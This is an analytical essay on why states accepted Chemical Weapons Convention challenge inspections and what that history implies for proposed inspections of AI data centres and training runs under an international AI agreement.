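At least one discovery began in August 2025, when chemical weapons experts from Assad's own programme told the Secretariat about a location with undeclared items. Inspectors had to wait until the new government could arrange a safe visit, which it did in January 2026, according to the OPCW (2026).

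A challenge inspection might not have found these weapons years earlier, because a request has to name a site and other governments may not have known which one to name. Inspecting each of the 100 suspected sites once, at 84 hours per site, would have taken 350 days of access in a country at war.

The Syrian case also shows a weakness in relying on routine inspections. Syria destroyed its declared stockpile, but other munitions were hidden at undeclared sites, the kind of site that had worried Bush in 1984. The hidden munitions came to light after a change of government.

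### Deterrent or dead letter

The right to request a challenge inspection could be deterring violations even though no state has used it. A government planning an undeclared weapons factory has to consider that satellite images or defectors could expose it, and that another member could have inspectors sent at short notice. If that risk persuades the government not to build, there is no factory to inspect and no request is made. Negotiators hoped for this deterrent effect, and the absence of requests fits it well.

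The absence of requests could equally mean that the threat of inspection deters violations or that states are unwilling to use the provision, so choosing between these explanations requires other evidence. Syria hid munitions for more than a decade after it joined. Western governments say that Russia has run two undeclared programmes, but they haven't requested a challenge inspection there. Each time a government says it is sure of a violation but doesn't request an inspection, future violators have less reason to expect one.

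The threat of a challenge inspection may still have limited the scale of cheating. If Blum is right that an ordinary laboratory made the epibatidine, Russia did not need a large plant, which inspectors would be more likely to recognise. But this is weak evidence of deterrence, because poisoning one person never required such a plant. The right to request an inspection has probably lost most of its deterrent effect on Russia. It may still help deter a weaker state from building a factory, though no known case demonstrates this.

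If the right to request a challenge inspection deters violations, states gave up substantial sovereignty in 1993, because no government can be certain of keeping a building closed, and each must prepare its secret sites for inspectors who may never come. If no state would use the right in practice, they gave up much less than the treaty's text suggests, because members' shared reluctance to accuse one another protects them all.

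If requests arrived at random at a steady rate of more than about one a decade, the probability of seeing none in nearly thirty years would be below 5 per cent. Even at one request a decade, spread evenly over 193 members, each member would have roughly a 1 in 1,900 chance of facing an inspection in a given year. The risk was higher for states under suspicion, such as Iran and Russia, and lower for most others.

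When governments joined, they could not have known that no state would request a challenge inspection. Britain rehearsed inspections at nuclear weapons sites, and Congress gave the President the power to refuse them, which suggests that both expected requests. Accepting these inspections was therefore a real concession, even if it has had little effect on governments since. It is weaker evidence that they would tolerate inspectors regularly arriving at secret sites. Syria has come closest to doing so. It accepted visits to sites named by other governments, but only after the United States had threatened to bomb it.

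## Which conditions made states accept inspection

Nearly every other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted inspections without a threat of air strikes. By 1992 chemical weapons had lost much of their value to the strongest armies, and the Cold War had ended. Iraq had used gas on Iran and on its own Kurdish population, and had then lost a war over Kuwait. The treaty's terms also helped by limiting what inspectors could see, reassuring industry and penalising states that stayed out. The order of events helps to separate these explanations, as do the cases in which governments refused.

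### The falling value of chemical weapons

In December 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union told each other how much chemical agent they held. The Americans declared 29,000 tonnes and the Soviets 40,000, according to *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The Pentagon had estimated the Soviet stock at 75,000 tonnes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

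Much of the American stock was old. The United States had made no chemical weapons between 1969 and 1987, and Congress had ordered the military to destroy the existing ones by 1997 because they were obsolete and dangerous. On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002, about 83 per cent below the declared American stock and 87 per cent below the declared Soviet one. According to a White House fact sheet (1990), inspectors would check the destruction on site, and at least half of each stock would be destroyed by the end of 1999.

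A month later Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, who would oppose the treaty in 1997, withdrew a request for $140 million to make new chemical shells and bombs and prepared to mothball the plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. The Soviet government said it had stopped production in early 1987. But as of September 1991, GAO reported, the Soviets had not chosen sites for destroying their weapons or approved the money for it, and the agreement had not taken effect.

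In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 98 per cent of the American stock within eight years of a treaty, and the last 2 per cent once every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, confirmed that the remainder was meant as a deterrent (*Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms*, Los Angeles Times). Developing countries objected that this would leave the great powers with weapons that everyone else had to give up. On 13 May 1991 Bush dropped the plan to keep the last 2 per cent until then. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, he promised to destroy the whole stock within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, and to renounce the weapons' use "for any reason, including retaliation" once the treaty took effect.

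By the time of the Kuwait crisis, American soldiers had come to think less of chemical weapons. *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Harris, Carus and Meselson, 1991) records a panel held during the crisis, where Seth Carus of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy said that many soldiers worried more about ordinary artillery and minefields than about gas. They had masks, suits and training against gas. The United States could not have answered an early Iraqi gas attack in kind, because it had no chemical weapons in the region and would have needed weeks or months to ship them. Carus thought American air power could punish an attacker without them.

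Protective equipment also makes cheating less dangerous. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist on the same panel, argued that a violator facing protected troops needs a larger programme to gain any military advantage, and that inspectors are more likely to find a larger programme.

Chemical weapons still had military value. The threat of them forces enemy soldiers into protective suits that hamper them, and Cheney had some attack aircraft modified to deliver the remaining stock. In 1986 the Association of the United States Army argued that the long halt in U.S. production gave Moscow no incentive to negotiate, and that only new weapons would (AUSA). Moscow accepted mandatory inspections after Congress approved limited production, so the argument may have been partly right, although the Soviets had already stopped their own production by then.

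Outside the two superpowers, interest in chemical weapons was growing. GAO reported that the number of countries with confirmed programmes rose from about five in 1984 to more than 20 in 1991. Chemical weapons still work against people without masks. Sudan's army developed and produced chemical bombs over six months in 2024, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026), which cites investigations by The New York Times and The Washington Post. Sudan is a member of the treaty, and the OPCW is still waiting for detailed evidence.

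Chemical weapons therefore lost military value mainly for rich armies with protective equipment and better ways to retaliate. Those armies gave up little by accepting a ban, but that does not by itself explain why their governments accepted inspectors. A weapon can be useless to the state that gives it up and still very dangerous to that state if another country cheats. That was still true of germ weapons for the United States in 2001, whereas gas had become less dangerous to its troops as well as less useful.

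### The end of the Cold War

The end of the Cold War cannot have caused the Soviet Union to accept mandatory challenge inspections, because Shevardnadze accepted them in August 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall opened and four before the Soviet Union dissolved. Relations with the United States were improving, but the two countries were still rivals with large armies facing each other in Europe.

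A change in how Soviet leaders judged the danger of inspections better explains why they accepted them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use memoirs and Politburo accounts of the missile talks in the same years. Gorbachev's circle concluded that the military resisted inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which would embarrass the generals but hardly change the balance of power. This evidence concerns missiles, but the same leaders decided whether to accept chemical weapons inspections.

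The United States moved the other way as the Cold War ended. After a policy review in August 1990, the administration wanted to limit challenge inspections near certain installations. In March 1991 it proposed letting the inspected state wait seven days before giving access, while a British proposal allowed two. Elisa Harris, then at the Brookings Institution, told the 1990 panel that some of the strongest opposition to the earlier, more open policy came from the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, which makes nuclear weapons. Officials there did not believe certain sites could admit Soviet inspectors.

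Better relations helped the United States and the Soviet Union practise inspections. Between June 1990 and February 1991 each sent three teams to see the other's chemical sites, and the Soviets visited a private American chemical plant. Better relations probably also made it easier to finish the treaty in 1992. But the biological talks of 1995 to 2001 failed even though the Cold War was over, and India and Pakistan both joined the chemical treaty while they were still rivals.

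### Iraq and the Gulf War

Iraq used gas against Iran and its Kurdish population in the 1980s, and Western companies supplied some of the ingredients. Between October 1987 and February 1988 an American firm, Alcolac International, shipped about 541 tonnes of the mustard gas precursor thiodiglycol that ended up in Iraq. The buyers' brokers falsified information on licence applications, and Alcolac's export manager used misleading shipping papers that helped hide the chemical's destination. The case showed how easily a determined buyer could get round export controls, which was an argument for banning the weapons themselves.

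The talks in Geneva had stalled for several years by 1989, despite the gas attacks. The Gulf War of 1991 had a more visible effect. Before the war, the Bush administration would not say whether it might answer an Iraqi gas attack with chemical weapons. In May, Bush gave the war as a reason for his pledge to renounce their use, and a senior official said it had created "a new urgency and, we think, a new opportunity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers to Renounce Use of Chemical Arms*. Bush also asked for a deadline and continuous sessions, and the negotiators finished 16 months later.

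The Gulf War sped up the ban and ended the American wish to keep a reserve, but it did not settle the main dispute over inspections or make the United States more willing to open its own sites. Bush's statement promised effective new measures for inspecting suspected sites, but the plan that the United States and three allies put forward that July gave the inspected state the final say over access.

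### Moral stigma

Political scientist Richard Price attributes restraint in using chemical weapons largely to a taboo. In *Norms and Deterrence*, he and Nina Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain how rarely states have used chemical or nuclear weapons. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he said that people grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing but never to those of civilians choking on gas. The longer the weapons went unused, the more people believed nobody should ever use them.

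Price saw the same pattern in Syria. In an October article, Price (2013) noted that both sides in the war denied using gas, which suggests that each thought it would lose its legitimacy by admitting it. In *The World's Red Line* (2013), he pointed out that a single large gas attack provoked the United States to act when more than 100,000 deaths had not.

The taboo against chemical weapons probably helped make it embarrassing to refuse a ban, and it gave governments a reason to give up weapons that still had some use. It explains less well why they accepted inspections. A 1925 protocol had already outlawed the first use of chemical weapons without any inspections. Biological weapons carry a stigma too, yet the United States rejected a protocol to inspect for them and faced few consequences. A government that negotiates a ban for fear of seeming to defend poison gas must still decide whether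 to let foreigners into a nuclear weapons store.

### What inspectors might learn

Coe and Vaynman give the most direct explanation of why governments resist inspectors. They argue that the access which shows compliance may also show a rival how to attack. Two rivals who both build weapons may end up with the same balance of power as before and less money, so both should prefer a deal. The usual explanation for why they don't make one is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but that doesn't explain why states don't prove their honesty by opening their territory.

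A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it doesn't pay, and they must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. If the first requires more openness than the second allows, no deal is possible. In simplified notation, and leaving out the lower weight that states give to future gains, the first requirement is:

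[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *L* ≥ *pG* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *L* is what the cheat loses when the deal collapses, *G* is what it gains from having the weapon, and *c* is the cost of trying. The cheat loses *L* even if it succeeds, because the model assumes that the new weapon becomes known at once.

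With invented values of 10 per cent for *p*, 10 for *L* and 1 for *c*, monitors must detect at least one cheating attempt in three if the weapon is worth 50 and one in nine if it is worth 30. If it is worth 20, the deal holds without monitoring. As gas became less useful to a cheat, weaker inspections, which expose fewer secrets, could deter cheating.

How much an inspection exposes depends on what else is in the building and how secretive the state is. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because spies could see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused inspection partly because it would have revealed how low its stocks were, or the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it. Chemical weapons are much harder to watch from outside than battleships.

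Managed access seems to work as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, though they do not discuss the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the missile talks, American negotiators settled on access to a single factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. In a chemical inspection, covering equipment and choosing rooms at random similarly hide most of what an enemy would want to know, while a large stockpile or production line remains hard to conceal.

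Selective chemical analysis can also help. Meselson noted that instruments could detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nerve agent, and that a tonne is a billion billion times as much. He thought no state could make militarily useful quantities and be confident that well-placed samples would miss them. The analysis can be limited to detecting banned substances, so it need not reveal anything else about the site. But inspectors have to be at the right site, and the treaty lets the host restrict their sampling.

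The choice of inspectors matters too. Coe and Vaynman argue that a neutral monitor could in principle let a state show compliance without endangering its security, if both sides trusted the monitor to report only violations. That trust failed in Iraq in the 1990s because the CIA reportedly placed agents in the UN inspection teams and used visits to contact coup plotters. The Convention's rules on who may join an inspection team reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

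The theory fits governments better than legislatures. Many American senators objected to inspections over warrants and trade secrets, which have little to do with the military balance. Coe and Vaynman treat domestic opposition mainly as a result of the security problem, since hawks complain when inspections limited enough to be safe would miss cheating. That explains part of the Senate debate, but not the rule that lets a factory owner demand a warrant.

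Unequal gains also help explain why the United States accepted inspection. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that policymakers usually pursue several together. American policy on chemical weapons fits this. Scowcroft observed in 1989 that cutting to equal levels would make the Soviets destroy far more than the Americans, and Congress had already ordered the government to scrap its old weapons. The United States could accept some exposure to inspectors in return for disarming others.

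### Industry and trade penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association told GAO that it did not oppose challenge inspections but wanted protection for business secrets. Its support probably mattered a good deal in the Senate, where the treaty had only seven votes to spare. Industry support mattered much less elsewhere. The Soviet state owned its chemical plants and needed no company's consent, and European drug firms cooperated with the biological weapons protocol, but the protocol still failed.

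Bush proposed the trade penalties in his May 1991 statement to reward members and put pressure on other states. They gave countries with chemical exports a good reason to join. But Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still outside the convention more than 25 years after the bans on trade with non-members began, so the penalties do little to sway a government with a strong security reason to refuse.

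### The states that stayed outside

In March 1991 the US Navy's director of intelligence named 14 countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact that probably had chemical weapons. Ten have since joined the treaty: China, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Myanmar, Pakistan, South Korea, Syria and Vietnam. The other four are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Suspected possession didn't prevent most of the 14 from joining, but every state outside the treaty except South Sudan was on that list.

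Egypt's refusal has more to do with Israel's nuclear weapons than with inspectors. In 1990 some Arab governments wanted Israel to give up those weapons and join the chemical treaty before they joined, and also wanted progress on the Palestinian question. Carus thought Egypt's real aim was to use the treaty to start talks about the Israeli nuclear programme. Algeria ratified in 1995, according to a list by the Arms Control Association, and Iran joined two years later, although Israel had met none of the conditions and the Iranian foreign minister had put the treaty's chances in the region at "somewhat near zero".

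Israel signed the Convention in 1993 but never ratified it. It sent six observers to the members' conference in 2024, and its ambassador addressed the conference (OPCW). Carus believed that Israel kept chemical weapons mainly to deter its neighbours from using theirs, and would have little wish to keep them if the neighbours disarmed. Israel may also worry about inspections, because it has never acknowledged its nuclear weapons and a challenge inspection could reach the sites that hold them. British trials suggested that a host can protect such a site during an inspection, but Britain did not have to hide that it was a nuclear power.

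North Korea did not formally answer the OPCW's approaches in the year to 2025. When Angola joined in 2015, The Trench, a disarmament website, put the chance of North Korea joining soon at almost nil because the country had no diplomatic contact with the organisation. North Korea is the kind of closed, militarised state for which Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous, and that may be why it stays out, but it may also simply value the weapons. Because it has not answered, we cannot separate the two reasons.

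South Sudan appears to have no objection to the convention. According to Arab News, one of its officials told an OPCW annual meeting that it had "no reason to sit on the fence" and had almost finished joining. It still had not joined in September 2025, probably because the new government of a poor country had neglected the matter.

### Acceptance under threat

Syria valued its chemical weapons when it agreed to give them up and joined the Convention in 2013. Carus had described them in 1990 as its deterrent against Israeli air raids and, to a limited degree, Israeli nuclear weapons. American air strikes would have harmed Assad more than inspections did, and he limited the harm from inspections by hiding part of the stock. Neither falling military value nor better relations with its enemies explains Syria's decision to join.

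Force is an unreliable way to make a state open up to inspectors, as Iraq shows. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service because they would have helped the United States overthrow him. He had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but could not prove it without making himself more vulnerable. If a threat is aimed at the regime as well as its weapons, honest disclosure can be more dangerous for its leader than obstructing inspectors.

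The Syrian government that took over after Assad fell had no such secrets to protect and much to gain from openness. The Syrian state news agency reported that the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Eyon, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, 2026). President Trump had said the day before that he would remove Syria from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism (i24NEWS, *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

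### Necessary and helpful conditions

The table sets the conditions against the main cases. It leaves out South Sudan, and several entries are judgements that a specialist might dispute.

| Condition | US and Soviet Union, chemical treaty | US, biological protocol | Syria, 2013 | Egypt and Israel | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon had lost value to the state | Mostly | Yes, renounced in 1969 | No | Doubtful | Probably not |
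| Cheating by others would do limited harm | Yes, to protected troops | No | Not a factor | No, cities at risk | Unclear |
| Main rivalry had eased | Partly in 1987, yes by 1992 | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Recent gas attacks gave urgency | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in the region | No |
| Stigma on the weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Industry support | Yes in the US | Weak | Not a factor | Unclear | Not a factor |
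| Rules to protect secrets | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of refusing | Losing the ban | Little | Air strikes | Trade limits | Trade limits |
| Result | Accepted | Refused | Accepted, then cheated | Outside | Outside |

Limits on inspectors' access seem necessary for a state that has military secrets and joins freely. The United States withdrew its demand for unlimited access once it faced inspection itself, and Britain backed challenge inspections with more confidence after learning how to protect its nuclear sites. These limits are not sufficient, because the states that refused were offered them too. Coercion can replace this condition, as it did in Syria, but with worse compliance.

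A state must also stand to lose something it cares about by refusing. This is nearly true by definition, since governments rarely accept a burden for nothing, so the useful question is what they stood to lose. In 1992, the United States stood to lose the chance to get rid of other countries' chemical weapons. The biological weapons talks offered no comparable chance.

A fall in the military value of chemical weapons was probably necessary for the two superpowers to accept inspection, because they would otherwise have found it much harder to give up their large stocks and to tolerate cheating. It was less clearly necessary for the ten other suspected possessors that joined. Industry's consent mattered where companies could influence a vote. The end of the Cold War, the Gulf War, the stigma and the trade penalties all seem to have helped, but for each of these, some state accepted inspection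 without it or refused despite it.

The table's five cases are too few to separate the effects of eight conditions, which can be present or absent in 256 combinations. The cases are also not independent, because Egypt's position depends on Israel's. Most of the 193 members had no chemical weapons and few secrets near a chemical plant, so their signatures do little to show which explanation is right.

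The order of events within each case is better evidence than the comparison between them. Moscow's concession came before the Cold War ended, and the American retreat on access came after Moscow had agreed. Bush gave up his reserve stock after the Gulf War, but Congress had ordered the old weapons destroyed before Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the Soviets were ready to eliminate theirs. Without the war, the treaty might have come a few years later, or the talks might have continued until a less willing government took office in Moscow or Washington.

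## Proposals to inspect frontier AI

No treaty provides for inspections of frontier AI, and governments have taken much smaller steps. In December 2026 the White House announced that six American companies would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The detailed plans for inspections come from researchers, and several borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

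### What inspectors would check

Developers create an AI model in a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Training sets the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model for customers, called inference, uses the same kind of chips. Inspectors could therefore check where the chips are, what a data centre contains, what its chips have computed, and what the resulting models can do.

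Counting chips is the simplest of these tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin at once if governments allowed entry. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a hidden centre may be hard to detect.

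*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which concerns US export controls, describes a procedure for such a count. Inspectors compare serial numbers and inventory records with what the owner reported to the US Commerce Department, and list any discrepancies in a final report. They need a reliable list of the chips beforehand to notice if any are missing. They should also check the credentials of the company's representatives. A 2026 US indictment alleges that men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and deceived inspectors.

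Training runs are harder to check. Researchers usually measure a run by the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. The count is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be, but inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Before testing the model itself, inspectors would have to confirm that they had the version the developer uses. Even then, Scher and Thiergart warn, model testing is not advanced enough to reveal many of the properties that matter.

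### What the proposals take from the chemical treaty

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification much as the chemical treaty does. Inspectors must check that uses of large numbers of chips match what owners declare, as in a routine inspection. They must also establish that there are no undeclared uses, either on known chips or in hidden data centres, which is the problem that challenge inspections address.

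Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

- security features inside the chips, which could keep a log of their activity
- network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

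Chemical inspectors already talk to staff and depend on intelligence from the requesting state. For AI, the three layers of equipment would have to do what sampling does for chemicals.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button", a set of controls that could stop any training run above a set size. They compare AI chips to the precursors of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention tracks precursors because they are easier to control than finished weapons, and chips may likewise be easier to control than finished models. Their plan includes a world registry of chips, audits of large data centres, and a right to request challenge inspections of sites suspected of exceeding the limit. They argue that the Convention's checks make a covert programme hard to hide. But Syria hid munitions while subject to those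 checks, and no state has used the Convention's right to request a challenge inspection, so a similar right for AI may add less than they expect.

The most detailed text is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much more capable than humans could kill everyone, so their limits are strict. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than developers used for some leading models of 2025, and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register each group's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips,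 and the connections between them. They would update the register every 90 days.

The draft's challenge inspections follow the chemical treaty in principle but differ in most of the details.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it | Needs consensus in a council that begins with only the United States and China |
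| Vote of the accused state | None | A veto, if it sits on the council |
| Access to an undeclared site | No later than 108 hours after the team lands | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Objections to inspectors | Only before notice of an inspection | The accused and the accuser both approve the team |
| People leaving the site | Inspectors may not search them | Officials may inspect them |
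| Number of inspections | No limit | 20 a year in each member's territory |

Inspectors would get in much faster under the draft than under the chemical treaty, but the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, which no member of the chemical treaty can do. The two countries most likely to break the agreement would therefore be the hardest to subject to challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification and receive everything the treaty's technical body learns. If other members have credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence, the draft also authorises "protective actions" against it, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack. A veto would not protect a suspected state from these actions, but they are far more dangerous than an inspection.

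### The chemical timetable at a data centre

Suppose a treaty adopted the draft's limits but kept the chemical treaty's timetable, and one member accused another of an illegal training run at an undeclared data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so 10,000 would take about 28 hours if the work divides evenly.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its landing and admit it within 108. A run that began when the team landed could finish before the inspectors reached the site, and the centre would have time for two more before they got inside.

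Most of the physical evidence would still be there. Nobody could move the building, its cooling system or its power supply in four and a half days. The chips would fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and inspectors at the fence would be checking the vehicles that left. Purchase orders, delivery notes and electricity bills would probably survive too, since suppliers keep copies. Those records could show that the centre had bought the chips and used them heavily. They would not easily show whether the chips had been training a model or serving customers, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could show this if a state were determined to deceive inspectors.

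The software, training data and stored models might no longer be at the site. A model is a file that can be deleted or copied, so its absence would not show that the training run never happened or that no copy existed elsewhere.

Once inside, the team would have 84 hours. If one inspector took five minutes to check a server, checking all 1,250 would take 104 hours of work, which four inspectors working eight-hour shifts could finish in time. A full count at a declared centre with 100,000 chips would need 38 people, but sampling would do nearly as well. If 1 per cent of the servers didn't match the register, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time and would take 25 hours of work.

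How well the chemical timetable works therefore depends on the accusation. Under the draft, an undeclared centre of this size is a violation whatever its chips have computed, and inspectors who arrived four days late could still prove it. An accusation about a particular run at a declared centre is much harder to settle. The chemical treaty allows faster access to declared plants, in about 27 hours, and the draft allows 24, but a centre with 100,000 chips could finish an illegal run in under three hours.

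These times are short because the draft's limit is strict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. A training run of that size would take 100,000 H100s about 12 days, and inspectors could arrive during it.

### Continuous monitoring and re-running declared work

Scher and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of declared data centres, because a visit may come too late. They list on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these methods did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch off the chips. For training runs between the two limits, the owner would submit all its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

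This part of the draft is modelled more on nuclear inspections than on chemical ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as usable now, but notes that occasional visits take a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously.

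Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check what the chips have been used for, similar to the bookkeeping at a chemical plant. The owner keeps a register of every job, inspectors confirm that it is accurate, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip time is too short for an illegal run. A stricter limit requires a more complete register. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimate of an H100's speed and covers 30 days of continuous work.

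| Data centre | Share of the month's chip time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Share for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 3.9% | Impossible within a month |
| 100,000 chips | 0.39% | 39% |

To rule out one illegal run, the larger centre would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of its chip time under the draft's limit, and just over 61 per cent under the looser limit.

Inspectors can't repeat a whole month's work, so they would re-run a random sample of declared jobs and compare the results. If 4 per cent of the jobs were false, a sample of 75 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. If 0.4 per cent were false, they would need a sample of about 750 for the same chance. This assumes that the jobs are equal in size and that re-running a false one always exposes it. Baker and colleagues say that better tests for falsified code and data still need to be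 developed.

The re-runs also need a facility that both sides trust, because they expose code and data that the computers used for checking could leak. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

Monitoring could also remove the need for one state to accuse another. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, proposes that unusual readings of chip use should trigger an inspection automatically, because states do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. An automatic trigger doesn't depend on why states hold back. But data centres that follow the rules would also produce unusual readings, so inspectors would need to know how often this happens before treating a reading as a sign of cheating. Sensors also cannot monitor a data centre that nobody has found.

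Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed a different form of continuous access, in which an independent evaluator inside the company could follow training and test whether a model had crossed agreed danger thresholds. *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, by the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express, compares this with Chinese rules, under which regulators can inspect training data and algorithms but outside evaluators have no continuing role in an AI laboratory. Amodei's evaluator could see a training run in progress, which a chemical-style inspector would usually miss. But the plan is for overseeing companies, and a rival government would want some way to know that the evaluator was independent.

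### Physical and digital evidence

| | Chemical plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| What a declaration would list | Listed chemicals, quantities, uses and owner | Chips, serial numbers, location and connections; large training runs with their code and data |
| Evidence likely to last | Residues in equipment, waste and soil; purchase records | Buildings, power supply and chips; purchase and electricity records |
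| Evidence that may disappear | Finished weapons and stored agent | Software, training data and stored models |
| What an honest owner would want to hide | Production methods, business plans, unrelated military work | Model weights, training methods, customers' data, unrelated military work |

Inspectors can find evidence of past activity more easily in a chemical plant than in a data centre, because reactions leave residues, while computations leave few traces unless somebody records them. Finding sarin in a commercial plant is also strong evidence of a violation, whereas the same chips can serve customers lawfully or train a banned model. In this respect a data centre is closer to a vaccine plant, whose equipment has both lawful and banned uses.

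AI equipment is easier to track than nuclear equipment. Chips carry serial numbers, and many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, according to Belfield. Goods under nuclear export controls each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find those with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

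But developers need less equipment each year to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls by two-thirds annually, so after three years a developer could match today's models with a twenty-seventh of the computation. The lethal dose of sarin stays the same, but a fixed limit on computing would allow steadily more capable models, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could enforce this by reviewing developers' code and data. The review would cover only monitored chips, so it could not stop secret research elsewhere, but it could keep the results from being used in the largest data centres.

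### Trade secrets

The main worry for a model's owner would be theft during an inspection. A competitor that steals a chemical process must still build a factory to use it, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the product itself and needs only chips to run it. The nearest parallel is the theft of a living strain from a drug company.

Belfield cautions that inspections could expose trade secrets, and he suggests limiting them to the largest clusters of chips. Because frontier training is so expensive, he expects that governments would need to watch only five to ten companies. Limiting inspections in this way protects most companies but misses smaller secret clusters. He cites the pharmaceutical industry as a precedent because it already has to protect secrets from inspectors. But American drug companies, which accept visits from their own regulators, were wary of international inspectors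 during the biological weapons talks. Belfield puts trial inspections last among the steps towards an international AI agency, after governments have built up joint testing and safeguards.

Under the draft agreement, owners would also supervise and log inspectors' access to data, and nobody could take a storage device out of the building. More sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might look unfair, and that verification could still leak secrets. Baker and colleagues want devices that examine data confidentially and reveal only whether someone has broken a rule, like Britain's pass-or-fail barrier for warheads. Here too, both governments would have to trust the device.

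### What remains untested

Inspectors could count chips, check serial numbers, install cameras and interview staff with little new technology. These methods would show where declared chips were, but could not show with much confidence how the chips had been used. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before use. A year later, Baker and colleagues wrote that a state could probably defeat the chip-based and sensor-based layers of verification until researchers made substantial progress. They said the missing pieces include suitable network taps, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and small computer clusters that rival states could guard jointly.

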